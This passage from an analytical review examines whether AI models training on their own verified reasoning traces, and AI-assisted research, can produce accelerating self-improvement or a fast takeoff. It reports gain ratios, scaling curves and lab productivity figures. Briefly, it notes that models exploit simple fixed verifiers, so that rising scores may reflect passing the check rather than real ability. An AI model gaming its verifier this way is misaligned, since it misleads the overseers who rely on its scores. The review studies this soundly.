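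This description doesn't fit a loop with a verifier, which trains only on the part of Q_t that passed a check, where the verdict depends on something outside the model. If a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, the check shows which 5% the successor should imitate, and this could not be learned from the model's output alone. Outside information can therefore keep entering the loop even when the share of fresh human text falls to zero. It enters slowly, because a verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit. The 5.3 million attempts in DeepSeek's R1-Zero run added at most about 660 kilobytes through these verdicts.

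Information is also a poor measure of ability. The rules of Go fit in a short program and determine which moves are best. AlphaGo Zero had those rules from the start and became stronger by working out their consequences. Even if there is a limit on how much a model can learn about P, we can't infer from it how much the model can gain by computing.

Zenil accepts part of this in a remark on reinforcement learning, exempting systems whose ground truth is "strictly encoded in a formal, executable environment". Absolute Zero, Strozzi's string puzzles and loops built on a proof checker all qualify. Zenil adds that learned verifiers are subject to the same collapse and that a model will exploit a simple fixed test such as matching an answer, but argues for these extensions without proving them. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiment with majority voting, the model ended up giving one answer to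 everything, much as Zenil predicts. Zhang's answer-key loop declined only slightly in its last two rounds.

Lee and colleagues' loop falls between these cases. The model judged its own work, which is a route to collapse according to the remark, but it also ran its code and could see whether the code worked. Two cycles are too few to tell whether this outside information is enough to keep the model from drifting.

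## What the cases share, and how gains change from round to round

The cases so far differ in where the problems came from, how reliable the verifier was and whether a stronger model helped. Gains in the table are in percentage points unless marked otherwise.

| Case | Source of problems | Verifier | Stronger teacher | Rounds | Gain per round | What ended the gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
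| AlphaGo Zero, three-day run | Self-play | Rules of Go | None | About 200 | Small | DeepMind ended the run |
| STaR without hints, GSM8K | Fixed set | Answer key | None | 36 | 0.2 on average | Problems GPT-J never solved |
| ReST-EM, PaLM 2-L on MATH | Fixed set | Answer key | None | 3 | 0.9 in the third | Probably overfitting |
| rStar-Math, Qwen 7B on MATH | Fixed set | Answer key and code checks | A DeepSeek model in round 1 | 4 | 31 in all, partly from search | Unclear |
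| R1-Zero to R1, AIME | Fixed set | Mostly answer keys and tests | None, though V3 tidied traces | 2 of imitation, 2 of reinforcement learning | 1.9 in all | Perhaps a score near its ceiling |
| o3 to GPT-5 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 1 | Unpublished | Unknown |
| Zhang, answer key only, GSM8K | Fixed set | Answer key | None | 5 | 4.3, 1.4, 0.4, −0.3, −0.5 | Probably faulty reasoning in the traces |
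| Zhang, extra checks, GSM8K | Fixed set | Answer key and three checks | None | 5 | 3.7, 2.5, 1.5, 1.3, 1.5 | Still rising |
| Strozzi, easy bank, four runs | Computer-generated | Exact interpreter | None | 2 | 7.2, 1.9 | Study ended |
| Strozzi, hard bank, four runs | Computer-generated | Exact interpreter | None | 2 | 5.1, 2.8 | Study ended |
| Absolute Zero, three model sizes | The model | Python | None | Continuous | 5.7 to 13.2 in all | Unclear |
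| R-Zero, Qwen3-4B | The model | Majority vote | None | 3 | 5.5, 0.3, 0.7 | Probably wrong labels |
| Shafayat and colleagues | People | Majority vote | None | Continuous | Not measured by round | The model gave every problem the same answer |
| Lee and colleagues, MLR-Bench | GPT-5.5 | The model itself | Only to write the tasks | 2 | 0.22, 0.60 (out of 10) | Study ended |

The verifier and the supply of problems seem to determine how long the gains last. AlphaGo Zero had an exact verifier and an opponent that improved with it, and it kept improving for far more rounds than any other case. The language-model loops usually lacked one of these. STaR and ReST-EM had a fixed set of problems, and R-Zero had an unreliable majority vote. Of the language-model loops, Absolute Zero comes closest to having both.

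A stronger teacher mostly affects the size of the gains, as in rStar-Math, which has the largest total among the language models.

Where a study reports every round, the first gain is usually the largest. The exceptions are the MLR-Bench result and three of the six models that Liu and colleagues tested, whose gains grew in the second round and shrank in the third. A second survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), similarly finds that AI systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but that existing studies don't show that improvement reliably accelerates.

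### The gain ratio

The gain ratio, r, is the improvement in one round divided by the improvement in the round before. If the first gain is g and r stays the same, the gains are g, gr, gr² and so on, and the total after n rounds is

g(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

When r is below 1, rⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches g / (1 − r). When r is 1, every round adds g, and when r is above 1, each round adds more than the last.

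In Strozzi's first training run, the gains on the easy bank were 6.4 and 2.3 points, so r is about 0.36 and the total gain would approach 6.4 / (1 − 0.36), or about 10 points. A third round would add 0.8 points and a fourth 0.3. The base model scored 46.7% with eight attempts, so the loop would level off near 57%, well short of the 68% the base model reached with 64 attempts.

On the hard bank, the gains in that run were 3.2 and 3.9 points, which gives an r of 1.22. A loop starting from 38% could not keep up this ratio, because it would pass 100% in its ninth round. Averaged over four runs, the ratios are 0.26 on the easy bank and 0.55 on the hard one, with limits of about 10 and 11 points.

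Two rounds can't settle which kind of loop this is. They give only one value of r, so they can't show whether r stays constant, as the formula assumes. That value is also very sensitive to error, because the score after the first round counts towards both gains. If luck made that score two points too high on the easy bank, the true gains were 4.4 and 4.3, and r was 0.98 instead of 0.36. On the hard bank, the spread across Strozzi's six splits of the examples implies a standard error of about 1.1 points for the first gain and 0.4 for the second. Shifting each gain by one standard error, in opposite directions, gives values of r from 0.8 to 2.1.

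Longer runs show how well the formula works. In Zhang's run with extra checks, the first two gains give an r of 0.68 and a predicted score of 90.3% after five rounds, and the actual score was 91.0%. In the answer-key run, the first two gains give a predicted limit of 86.9%. The score peaked at 86.6% but then fell, which the formula can't represent when r is positive. R-Zero's last two gains give a ratio of 2.3, only because the second gain was close to zero.

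A score that can't exceed 100% also forces r down eventually. A model that starts at 40% and gains five points a round reaches 100% after 12 rounds. The MLR-Bench result is already close to its limit. The second cycle added almost three times as many finished papers as the first, but only 10 of the 60 papers were still unfinished afterward, so r could be at most 0.71 in the next cycle.

The ratio can therefore fall even when progress is steady. A model that halves its errors every round might go from 50% to 75% to 87.5% correct, so its second gain in points is half its first, a ratio of 0.5. When comparing types of task, Strozzi corrects for this by dividing each gain by the room left for improvement. Applying this correction to the four-run averages doesn't remove the slowdown. The first round closed 13% of the remaining gap on the easy bank and 8% on the hard bank, while the second closed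 4% and 5%.

Another solution is a score with no upper limit, such as an Elo rating. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) uses Elo ratings for agents that are not language models, and finds that the ratings rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute. If each round uses the same amount of compute, the ratio r then stays below 1 but approaches it, as with Jones's Hex programs. Each gain is smaller than the last, but the total grows without limit. A fixed limit follows only if r stays below some number less than 1.

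### What one correct trace costs

The gain ratio leaves out what each round costs. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and let N be the average number of attempts needed for one correct trace. The first attempt always happens. With probability 1 − p it fails, and the model is back where it started, so

N = 1 + (1 − p)N, which gives N = 1/p

If each attempt takes 20,000 tokens, the costs are as follows.

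| Success rate | Attempts per correct trace | Tokens per correct trace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 40,000 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 400,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 20 million |

If training raises the success rate on a hard problem from 0.001 to 0.05, the successor needs one-fiftieth as many tokens to produce a correct trace for that problem. But it also has less to learn from the problem, so the laboratory moves on to new ones. If the successor solves those at a rate of 0.001, a correct trace again takes 20 million tokens, or 40 million if the attempts must also be twice as long. The number of tokens needed to produce a correct trace stays level only if each successor improves on the next set of problems about as much as the last successor did.

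Giving up after a set number of failures doesn't change the average number of attempts per correct trace for a given problem, but it changes the mix of problems the traces come from. Suppose half the problems in a set have a success rate of 0.5 and half a rate of 0.001. With one attempt at each problem, the easy half yields 500 correct traces for every one from the hard half. If each problem gets up to 1,000 attempts, stopping at the first correct trace, the ratio is about 1.6 to 1. Liu and colleagues prove that a higher limit on attempts improves the guaranteed score of the next model, because the training set then covers more problems and represents them more evenly.

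Wrong solutions also make up a larger share of the traces a verifier accepts when problems are hard. Suppose the verifier accepts every correct solution and one in a thousand wrong ones. If the model's success rate is 0.5, about one accepted trace in a thousand is wrong, but if it is 0.001, about half are wrong.

Reinforcement learning has a similar drawback, because it learns only from problems where some attempts succeed and others fail. DeepSeek used 16 attempts per problem. If the model's success rate on a problem is 0.1%, all 16 fail more than 98% of the time, and if it is 99%, all 16 succeed 85% of the time. The useful problems lie between these extremes, and they become easier as the model improves. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) got better final results when they permanently removed any problem the model had solved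 in at least 90% of its attempts.

### Reinforcement learning and the S-shaped curve

Reinforcement learning updates the model continuously, so researchers usually plot its score against compute instead of counting rounds. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 hours of graphics-processor time on finding the shape of that curve. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 others from the same collection. The scores followed

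R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent, R₀ is the starting score, and A is the ceiling, the score the model approaches as compute grows without limit. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

For their best method, Khatri and colleagues report a B of about 2. With that value, successive doublings of compute have these effects.

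| Compute, as a multiple of C_mid | Share of the eventual gain | Added by the last doubling | Gain ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 2% | | |
| 1/4 | 6% | 4 points | |
| 1/2 | 20% | 14 points | 3.2 |
| 1 | 50% | 30 points | 2.1 |
| 2 | 80% | 30 points | 1.0 |
| 4 | 94% | 14 points | 0.5 |
| 8 | 98% | 4 points | 0.3 |

A training run can therefore have a gain ratio well above 1 early and still be approaching a ceiling. A small early rise, like the one on the hard bank in Strozzi's first run, is as consistent with the bottom of this curve as with compounding.

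The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of a run, then continued the run to 100,000 hours, and the scores stayed close to the forecast. They estimated that their method could reach at most 61% on the 8-billion-parameter model, with a margin of two points based on three runs.

Different methods had different ceilings, and some that looked better at first did worse with more compute. Calculating the model's final layer with greater numerical precision raised one ceiling from 52% to 61%. Allowing solutions of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the smaller one using a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. The formula applies to one model and one collection of problems, which the model worked through repeatedly. A new base model or harder problems could move the ceiling,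 so the 61% isn't a limit on trace loops in general.

### The price of each further gain

Toby Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) uses OpenAI's published charts to estimate how quickly the company's reasoning models improved with more compute. In the chart for o1, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%. The same increase in the compute the model used to think raised it from about 20% to 80%. The training line is about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take about 10,000 times the compute. A later chart, which included o3, showed a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

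Each tenfold increase in compute therefore added about 16 points. If each round uses ten times as much compute as the one before, the gain stays about the same from round to round, which is a gain ratio of 1.

Ord argues that this was feasible only because reinforcement learning began as a tiny share of training compute. If it starts at 1% of the compute used for pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training compute. Once it uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. He thought xAI had reached this point with Grok 4 in July 2025, and that the other leading laboratories were probably not far behind. He estimated that a gain as large as the step between successive numbered GPT models, up to GPT-4, would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning compute.

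That last figure is the least certain. It combines the o1 and o3 charts with separate estimates of how thinking time trades off against pre-training, and the published o1 charts had no numbers on their compute axes. It also assumes the methods stay the same, but Khatri and colleagues found that better methods could raise both the ceiling and the speed of progress.

The two analyses measure different quantities, so their figures for speed don't necessarily conflict. On a curve with a B of 2, a model needs four times the compute to go from 20% to 80% of its eventual gain. Ord's factor of 10,000 is for going from a score of 20% to 80% on the AIME. Khatri and colleagues followed one model on one type of problem, and 60% of its eventual gain is much less than 60 percentage points. The line through OpenAI's results covers two models, and OpenAI may have changed the problems and the method between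 them.

### Measurements from 2026

Researchers in 2026 have often used a straight line instead of an S-curve:

R(C) = R_ref + b · log₁₀(C / C_ref)

R_ref is the score at a chosen amount of compute, C_ref, and every tenfold increase in compute adds b to the score. Unlike the S-curve, this line has no ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that Meta reported this kind of growth in training scores for its model Muse Spark.

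Cheng and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps, fitted the straight line and the S-curve to the scores, and then continued training to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. Both curves fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly and diverged only afterwards. A run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while a run on mathematics and programming began to level off, as expected from the S-curve. A straight line over a short range is therefore weak evidence that no ceiling exists. The forecasts were less reliable for programming and planning than for mathematics.

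Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, make the same point about ceilings. They used the straight line because most of their runs were too short to show where the scores would level off. They experimented on chess, where small models take little enough compute to train many times. They pre-trained models on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles with known solutions.

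Models pre-trained on more games also improved faster in reinforcement learning, and b grew roughly in line with the logarithm of the amount of pre-training data. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of mainly mathematical text. When a laboratory trains a successor on a better base model, some of the faster progress may therefore come from the base model rather than the predecessor's traces. Traces could still contribute indirectly if the laboratory used them to improve pre-training, as Bubeck's account of GPT-5 suggests, but the experiment didn't test that.

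The measured gain also depends on the score used. In the larger chess models, pass@1 kept rising with more reinforcement learning, while pass@16 stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly. Shen and colleagues found that training on hard puzzles made the model more likely to choose some correct moves it had almost never chosen before, but also wrong moves it already preferred.

Cheng and colleagues found that pass@1024 fell more often than it rose, but training on mathematics raised it from 34% to 51% on BoxNet, a planning task. They prove that a model can raise or lower its score at a large k just by changing how often it uses strategies it already has. A rise in pass@1024 therefore does not by itself show that a model has learned a new strategy.

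### A decisive experiment

To test whether a trace loop reinforces itself, researchers would need to run it beside a control that starts from the same base model. In the loop, each successor would write the traces for the next, while in the control the original model would write them all. If the loop's lead kept growing, better models would be producing better training data. Singh and colleagues made a small version of this comparison with three rounds of ReST-EM, but did not repeat it.

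The loop and the control need the same total compute, including what is used on failed attempts and on checking them. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) is a useful model for this accounting. It keeps the total roughly constant, varies how much goes to model size, search, learning and feedback, and counts the compute that the reward system uses.

Both sides of the comparison need the same problems in the same order. A small fixed set would guarantee that the gains die out, so researchers should prepare harder problems for the later rounds in advance. If they chose new problems in response to the loop's progress, they couldn't separate the effect of better traces from the effect of better problems.

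**Teacher.** No stronger model should write solutions, problems or feedback. The base model's training data should also be free of such help, which is hard to ensure with web text. The chess models of Shen and colleagues would suit this part of the test because they learned from human games and their first reasoning traces were sampled from models of the same kind.

The verifier must stay the same in every round, and researchers should audit a sample of the traces it accepts each time. Otherwise a rising score might mean only that the model has become better at passing the verifier's check.

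The experiment would also need more rounds and more repetitions than any of the language-model studies in the table. Based on the variation between Strozzi's four runs, researchers would need about 18 runs on the hard bank and 44 on the easy one to detect a second gain one point larger than the first, with the difference at twice its standard error. They would probably need more, because an error in the score after round one pushes the two gains in opposite directions. Strozzi's whole study ran on a single consumer graphics card, so this is feasible for small models. For a frontier model, a laboratory would have to train several generations twice, once with their predecessors' traces and once without.

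## Whether the loop supports a fast takeoff

AI can help build better AI along two paths, which arguments about takeoff often conflate. On the data path, a model writes solutions, problems or explanations, and its successor trains on them. On the research path, a model writes code, runs experiments and looks for better ways to train. If a model solves 10,000 problems, its successor gets 10,000 training examples, but the training method stays the same. Finding a way to train with half the computing power, by contrast, reduces the computing power needed for every later training run, whoever wrote the data. The paths can overlap, as when Claude Sonnet 5 worked out what data a stronger Claude should learn from.

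The arguments of Gwern, Todd and Bubeck concern the data path, which includes trace loops. The older case for a fast takeoff, in which an AI redesigns itself, concerns the research path. In a 2007 passage that Nathan Lambert quotes in Interconnects, Yudkowsky wrote that such an AI would bring benefits only once it had some intelligence. His argument predates reasoning models and doesn't depend on a model learning from its own solutions, so evidence that trace loops work or level off has little bearing on it.

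### Repeated distillation in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of a fast takeoff, uses both paths. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which by January 2027 trains its model, Agent-2, every day on data that the previous day's version wrote. OpenBrain filters this data for quality and also pays people billions of dollars to record themselves doing long tasks. By March, Agent-2 copies fill three data centres and write training data, while two more data centres are used to update the weights.

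The method, iterated distillation and amplification, is expert iteration under another name. OpenBrain amplifies a model, M₀, by spending far more computation than usual on each answer, then trains M₁ to reach the same results quickly, and starts again:

M₀ → Amp(M₀) → M₁ → Amp(M₁) → M₂

The scenario cites AlphaGo as a precedent. According to the scenario, early versions of the method have worked for years in mathematics and programming, where something can check the answer. But it also assumes that by March 2027 models have become good at judging more subjective work, so the method can improve them at many tasks.

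The evidence for that last step is thin. Lee and colleagues' model came to agree more with outside judges of research projects, but its typical finished paper was no better. Without a better judge, OpenBrain's distillation would be limited to fields where programs can check the results.

Much of the speed in the story comes from the research path. *AI 2027* measures it with a progress multiplier, where 1.5 means that a week of research with AI improves algorithms as much as 1.5 weeks without it. Agent-1 eventually doubles the pace and Agent-2 triples it. Agent-3 does the work of 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up 30 times, yet the multiplier reaches only 4 because of bottlenecks and diminishing returns to more coding. Research by thousands of Agent-2 copies also helps find the improved distillation method, which makes better training data possible, so distillation does not produce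 the takeoff by itself.

A high multiplier also doesn't remove the limits on what research can find. If the cost of training a given model had been halving every year, a multiplier of 100 would halve it every 3.65 days. The authors think this might continue for five or ten halvings before progress reached the same limit that human researchers would have reached years later. They present the scenario as one possible future whose pace could be up to five times slower or faster. In July 2025 they moved their median forecast for a superhuman coder a year and a half later.

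### Altman's remark and the laboratories' figures

In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that AI had reached "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". According to Fortune (2025), he meant that researchers were using AI to develop better AI, and he cited scientists who reported being two or three times more productive. The longer passage in thezvi's *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* adds an economic loop, in which the value AI creates pays for more infrastructure. Neither claim depends on reasoning traces, and Altman did not predict a sudden break. According to Fortune (2026), he thinks the transformation begins while people remain in control and daily life still seems normal.

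Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* has more figures, and nearly all of them concern the research path.

| Measure | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May |
| Code merged per engineer per day, relative to 2024 | 1× | 8×, second quarter |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26%, six months before | 76%, May |
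| Speed-up of a small model-training program | About 3×, May 2025 | About 52×, April |
| Claude's next research step judged better than a person's | 51%, November 2025 | 64%, April |

A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the training program four times faster, so Claude is far ahead on that task. The other figures need more caution. Anthropic says that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The comparison of research steps used 129 moments that Anthropic picked because the researcher had taken a wrong turn, and another copy of Claude judged the answers. In a staff poll, the median estimate among 130 respondents was that they produced four times as much with Claude as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that it is hard to get well-calibrated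 answers to such surveys.

OpenAI's self-improvement index is an attempt to measure research ability with a single score. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% on it, against 41.7% for GPT-5.5, according to Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), a Chinese overview of recursive self-improvement. The tasks include debugging research systems and running machine-learning experiments, but OpenAI has not published the full set or how it weights them. Huxiu also points out that the index measures how well a model takes part in AI research. It doesn't measure whether an improved model is better at producing the next improvement.

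It is still an open question whether systems that improve themselves also get better at doing so. Huxiu describes AIDE², which ran unattended for eight days and produced seven successive improvements, with gains on tasks it had not seen. Nobody has shown that the later versions were better at improving a system than the earlier ones. Similarly, most trace-loop experiments measure whether a successor solves more problems, and few measure whether it writes better training data.

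Google's leaders have begun to talk in the same terms. The Random Archivist's personal newsletter, *2027*, reports that co-founder Sergey Brin said in October 2026 that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". Two weeks later, chief executive Sundar Pichai said that AI was already speeding up training and releases. Without figures, it is hard to know how much weight to give these remarks.

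### Lambert's three frictions

Lambert accepts that models are improving themselves but expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight. Most of his reasons concern research.

He thinks the research that AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's error on a test set, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. In post-training, he says, over 90% of the difficulty lies in gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially without damaging the model elsewhere. During his doctorate, people had high hopes for software that would automatically search for better model designs, but it never changed his job.

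He also expects each additional agent to help less. A researcher gains a great deal from three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks for agents every day. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. Lambert uses Amdahl's law, a formula from computer design, to illustrate the limit. If a share f of the work becomes s times faster and the rest doesn't change, then

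overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI makes 80% of research ten times faster, research as a whole goes 3.6 times faster. The overall speed-up never exceeds fivefold, however fast that 80% becomes.

The remaining friction comes from money and politics. The research computers are worth billions of dollars, and people will keep arguing over which projects get them. Lambert considers this a smaller obstacle, but it makes companies unlikely to let AI agents use a large share of those computers unsupervised.

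Anthropic has already met the limit that Amdahl's law describes. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck there as Claude wrote more code. The multiplier of 4 in *AI 2027* is also the most that Amdahl's law allows if AI can't speed up a quarter of the work. Lambert and *AI 2027* therefore disagree less about coding agents than about whether AI will soon take over the rest of the work.

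Anthropic replies that the loop might support a fast takeoff. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart. Most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and Claude already does much of that work. Models may also learn to judge what to try next, as they have learned other skills they once lacked, and the rise from 51% to 64% is early evidence that they are doing so. Anthropic also found that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

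Anthropic also argues that progress would keep compounding even if Claude never developed good judgement, because each researcher would direct far more work. This argument is less convincing. If people keep 5% of the work and AI does the rest instantly, research goes 20 times faster. That would be an enormous change, but research would not speed up further unless the human share kept shrinking.

One of Lambert's readers replied that newer models will be much better at creating useful synthetic data and that mathematics offers a nearly unlimited supply. This argument has some merit, because a trace loop avoids the problem of managing agents. A model can attempt 300 theorems without anyone having to think of 300 research projects. But plentiful data doesn't guarantee growing gains, and in most of the trace-loop experiments the gains shrank. Lambert's worry about narrowness also applies, since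 a model that proves more theorems is not necessarily better at designing training runs.

### Data for work that programs can't check

The argument that data will slow a takeoff applies directly to the data path. Transformer accepts that synthetic data works well in mathematics and programming, but has doubts about skills that people learn on the job and rarely write down. Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), told Transformer that AI research itself depends on such skills, including designing experiments, coordinating many projects and running huge computing clusters. Much of the data that would teach them doesn't exist. Reed thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, companies would need months of recordings to begin, the first attempt would fail, and learning to use the new kind of data would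 take even longer.

People who build training environments describe a similar shortage. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which makes these environments for several leading AI companies. It needs experts in attacking AI systems to write tasks that teach models to resist attack, but the number of such experts available to hire is limited. If companies expand too quickly, he warns, "you'll just produce slop". Models can't easily make up for the shortage, because a model that doesn't understand a messy real-world task can't write good examples of it.

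Tom Davidson, who studies takeoff at the research group Forethought, gives the best reply. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, far less practice than Waymo's cars needed, so learning from little data is possible. If automated researchers found a learning algorithm that efficient, models could practise mostly in digital environments and would need only a little human data to confirm that their skills carried over. Davidson also expects companies to pay whatever the data costs. They already spend billions of dollars a year on data from outside suppliers, and by some guesses they use about 20% of their computing to generate data.

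This reply relies on the research path. Davidson expects AI researchers to invent a method that needs fewer lessons; he doesn't claim that today's models can write their own lessons in law or chip manufacturing. But Reed thinks automated researchers will find new paradigms hardest. The example of the teenager shows only that a method that needs fewer lessons can exist, since evolution and sixteen years of moving around the world came before the 20 hours. If Davidson is right, a takeoff could be fast without much help from reasoning traces. Reed's view implies that the traces won't cover the skills that matter.

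### A model of the feedback

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* puts the research path into equations. Its main variables are

- A, algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the same capability takes half as much training compute;
- T, training compute;
- C, the capabilities of AI models, which depend on A and T;
- R, research effort, which combines human researchers, AI researchers and the computing power for experiments.

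Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this circle could make progress accelerate with human labour and compute held fixed. Simplifying their notation, the condition is

r × u × c > 1

Here r is the return to research, the long-run percentage gain in A from 1% more research effort. The uplift, u, is the proportional increase in research effort when models gain one point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The last term, c, is the number of index points that models gain per unit increase in the natural logarithm of A.

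Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the paper sets r to ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. It estimates c at 6.5 from how index scores rise with training compute. The condition then requires u to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to meet the condition.

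There is almost no direct evidence about u. For a rough estimate, the paper compares Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. If AI gave engineers no clear benefit then and makes them four times as productive now, the uplift is ln 4 / 16, or about 9% per point. That makes the product r × u × c about 0.56. Passing the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold productivity gain. As with a gain ratio below 1, each round of feedback adds less than the last. A 1% improvement in algorithms would eventually lead to another 0.56%, then 0.32%, and so on, adding up to about 2.3%.

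The fourfold figure comes from Anthropic's own staff and is probably too high. If the true gain were twofold, the top of the range in METR's survey of technical workers, u would be about 4% and the product 0.28. But the threshold is also uncertain, because researchers disagree about how fast algorithms improve. The next table varies that rate across estimates the paper cites and keeps the paper's other assumptions.

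| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research, r | Uplift needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3× (the paper's choice) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5× | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10× | 2.10 | 7% |

At the highest rate, the rough estimate of 9% would pass the test. That result requires two generous numbers at once, and research effort may be growing faster than the paper assumes, which would lower r. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Still, the finding that feedback is too weak for self-sustaining acceleration depends on inputs that could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

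Cunningham and colleagues also think u is rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They list many things that might stop an acceleration, including shortages of compute, data and political support. In a note on the paper written for METR, two of them say that the evidence for the technical limits isn't overwhelming and that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration".

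An acceleration could also begin and then stop. Suppose training has two stages that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that stage's compute by a factor of ten reduces the total from 100 units to 55, and eliminating it reduces the total to 50. Further progress then depends on improving the other stage. The paper calls such episodes growth spurts and predicts larger ones where results are easy to verify.

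### Where traces would enter the model

Data is a separate input to C. In the paper's larger model, more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more data, which makes AI more capable. A trace loop would skip the money step, because models would produce the data themselves. Suppose 1% more capability raises the rate at which models produce useful data by a%, and 1% more useful data raises capability by b%. By the same reasoning as before, this loop would accelerate on its own only if a × b were greater than 1.

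No trace-loop experiment has measured a and b in these units. On fixed sets of problems the gains usually shrank, which suggests that b falls as the model learns what it can from the problems. But the strengths of separate loops add together in the paper's framework. If the research loop has a strength of 0.56, a trace loop would need a strength of only 0.44 to bring the total to 1. A trace loop that would die out alone could therefore matter a good deal alongside automated research.

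Traces could be counted twice, because researchers usually estimate A as whatever improvement compute doesn't explain, which already includes better training data. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. They think that better filtering of pre-training data gives a one-time boost, but that AI could keep helping to produce post-training data and design training environments.

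The paper separates narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones have to feed back into algorithm research for algorithmic progress to accelerate. Traces are most plentiful in mathematics and programming, so they mainly strengthen the narrow capabilities. A laboratory's algorithms could then improve faster and faster while most of the economy changed slowly. By Christiano's test, which is based on how quickly world output doubles, that would not yet be a fast takeoff.

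### What measured progress shows

Epoch AI's index rose faster after 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and has since climbed by about 14 to 16 points a year. The paper defines C as the exponential of the index, so a steady number of points each year means C grows at a steady rate. Self-sustaining acceleration would add more points each year. So far, the growth rate seems to have increased only once. That is more progress than the one-time jump and return to the old rate that Gwern thought possible, but it gives no sign of a takeoff.

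The index can't settle the matter, though, because training compute has also grown four- to fivefold a year. With the paper's value of 6.5, that growth alone would add 9 to 10 points a year, and a tripling of algorithmic efficiency would add another 7. The total of about 16 to 17 is close to the measured rate without any acceleration. This is only a consistency check, since the 6.5 comes from the same index, but it does show how large a contribution from AI could go unnoticed. If AI made algorithmic progress 28% faster, the index would gain two more points a year, the whole difference between 14 and 16.

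The newest measurement comes from an 11-week study of Anthropic that METR published in November 2026, drawing on interviews, confidential research and unreleased models. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, with much uncertainty, and found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck in the coming year. It also said that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training.

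Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. This fits Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, in which the company reported that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of the pace. It can also fit the steady index, which tracks the best models from all companies, because one company can speed up while the overall frontier advances at the same rate.

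Outsiders can't check the estimate properly. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) points out that Anthropic commissioned the study and redacted the evidence METR considered most useful, on the grounds that it might help competitors. The company was also about to sell shares to the public. Salvaggio describes AI's contribution as help developing code, so the finding applies to the research path and provides little evidence about traces.

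METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. But Cunningham and colleagues note that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. Staff numbers at the leading laboratories have also been growing two- to threefold a year. The 1.9 figure therefore doesn't show that the acceleration is self-sustaining.

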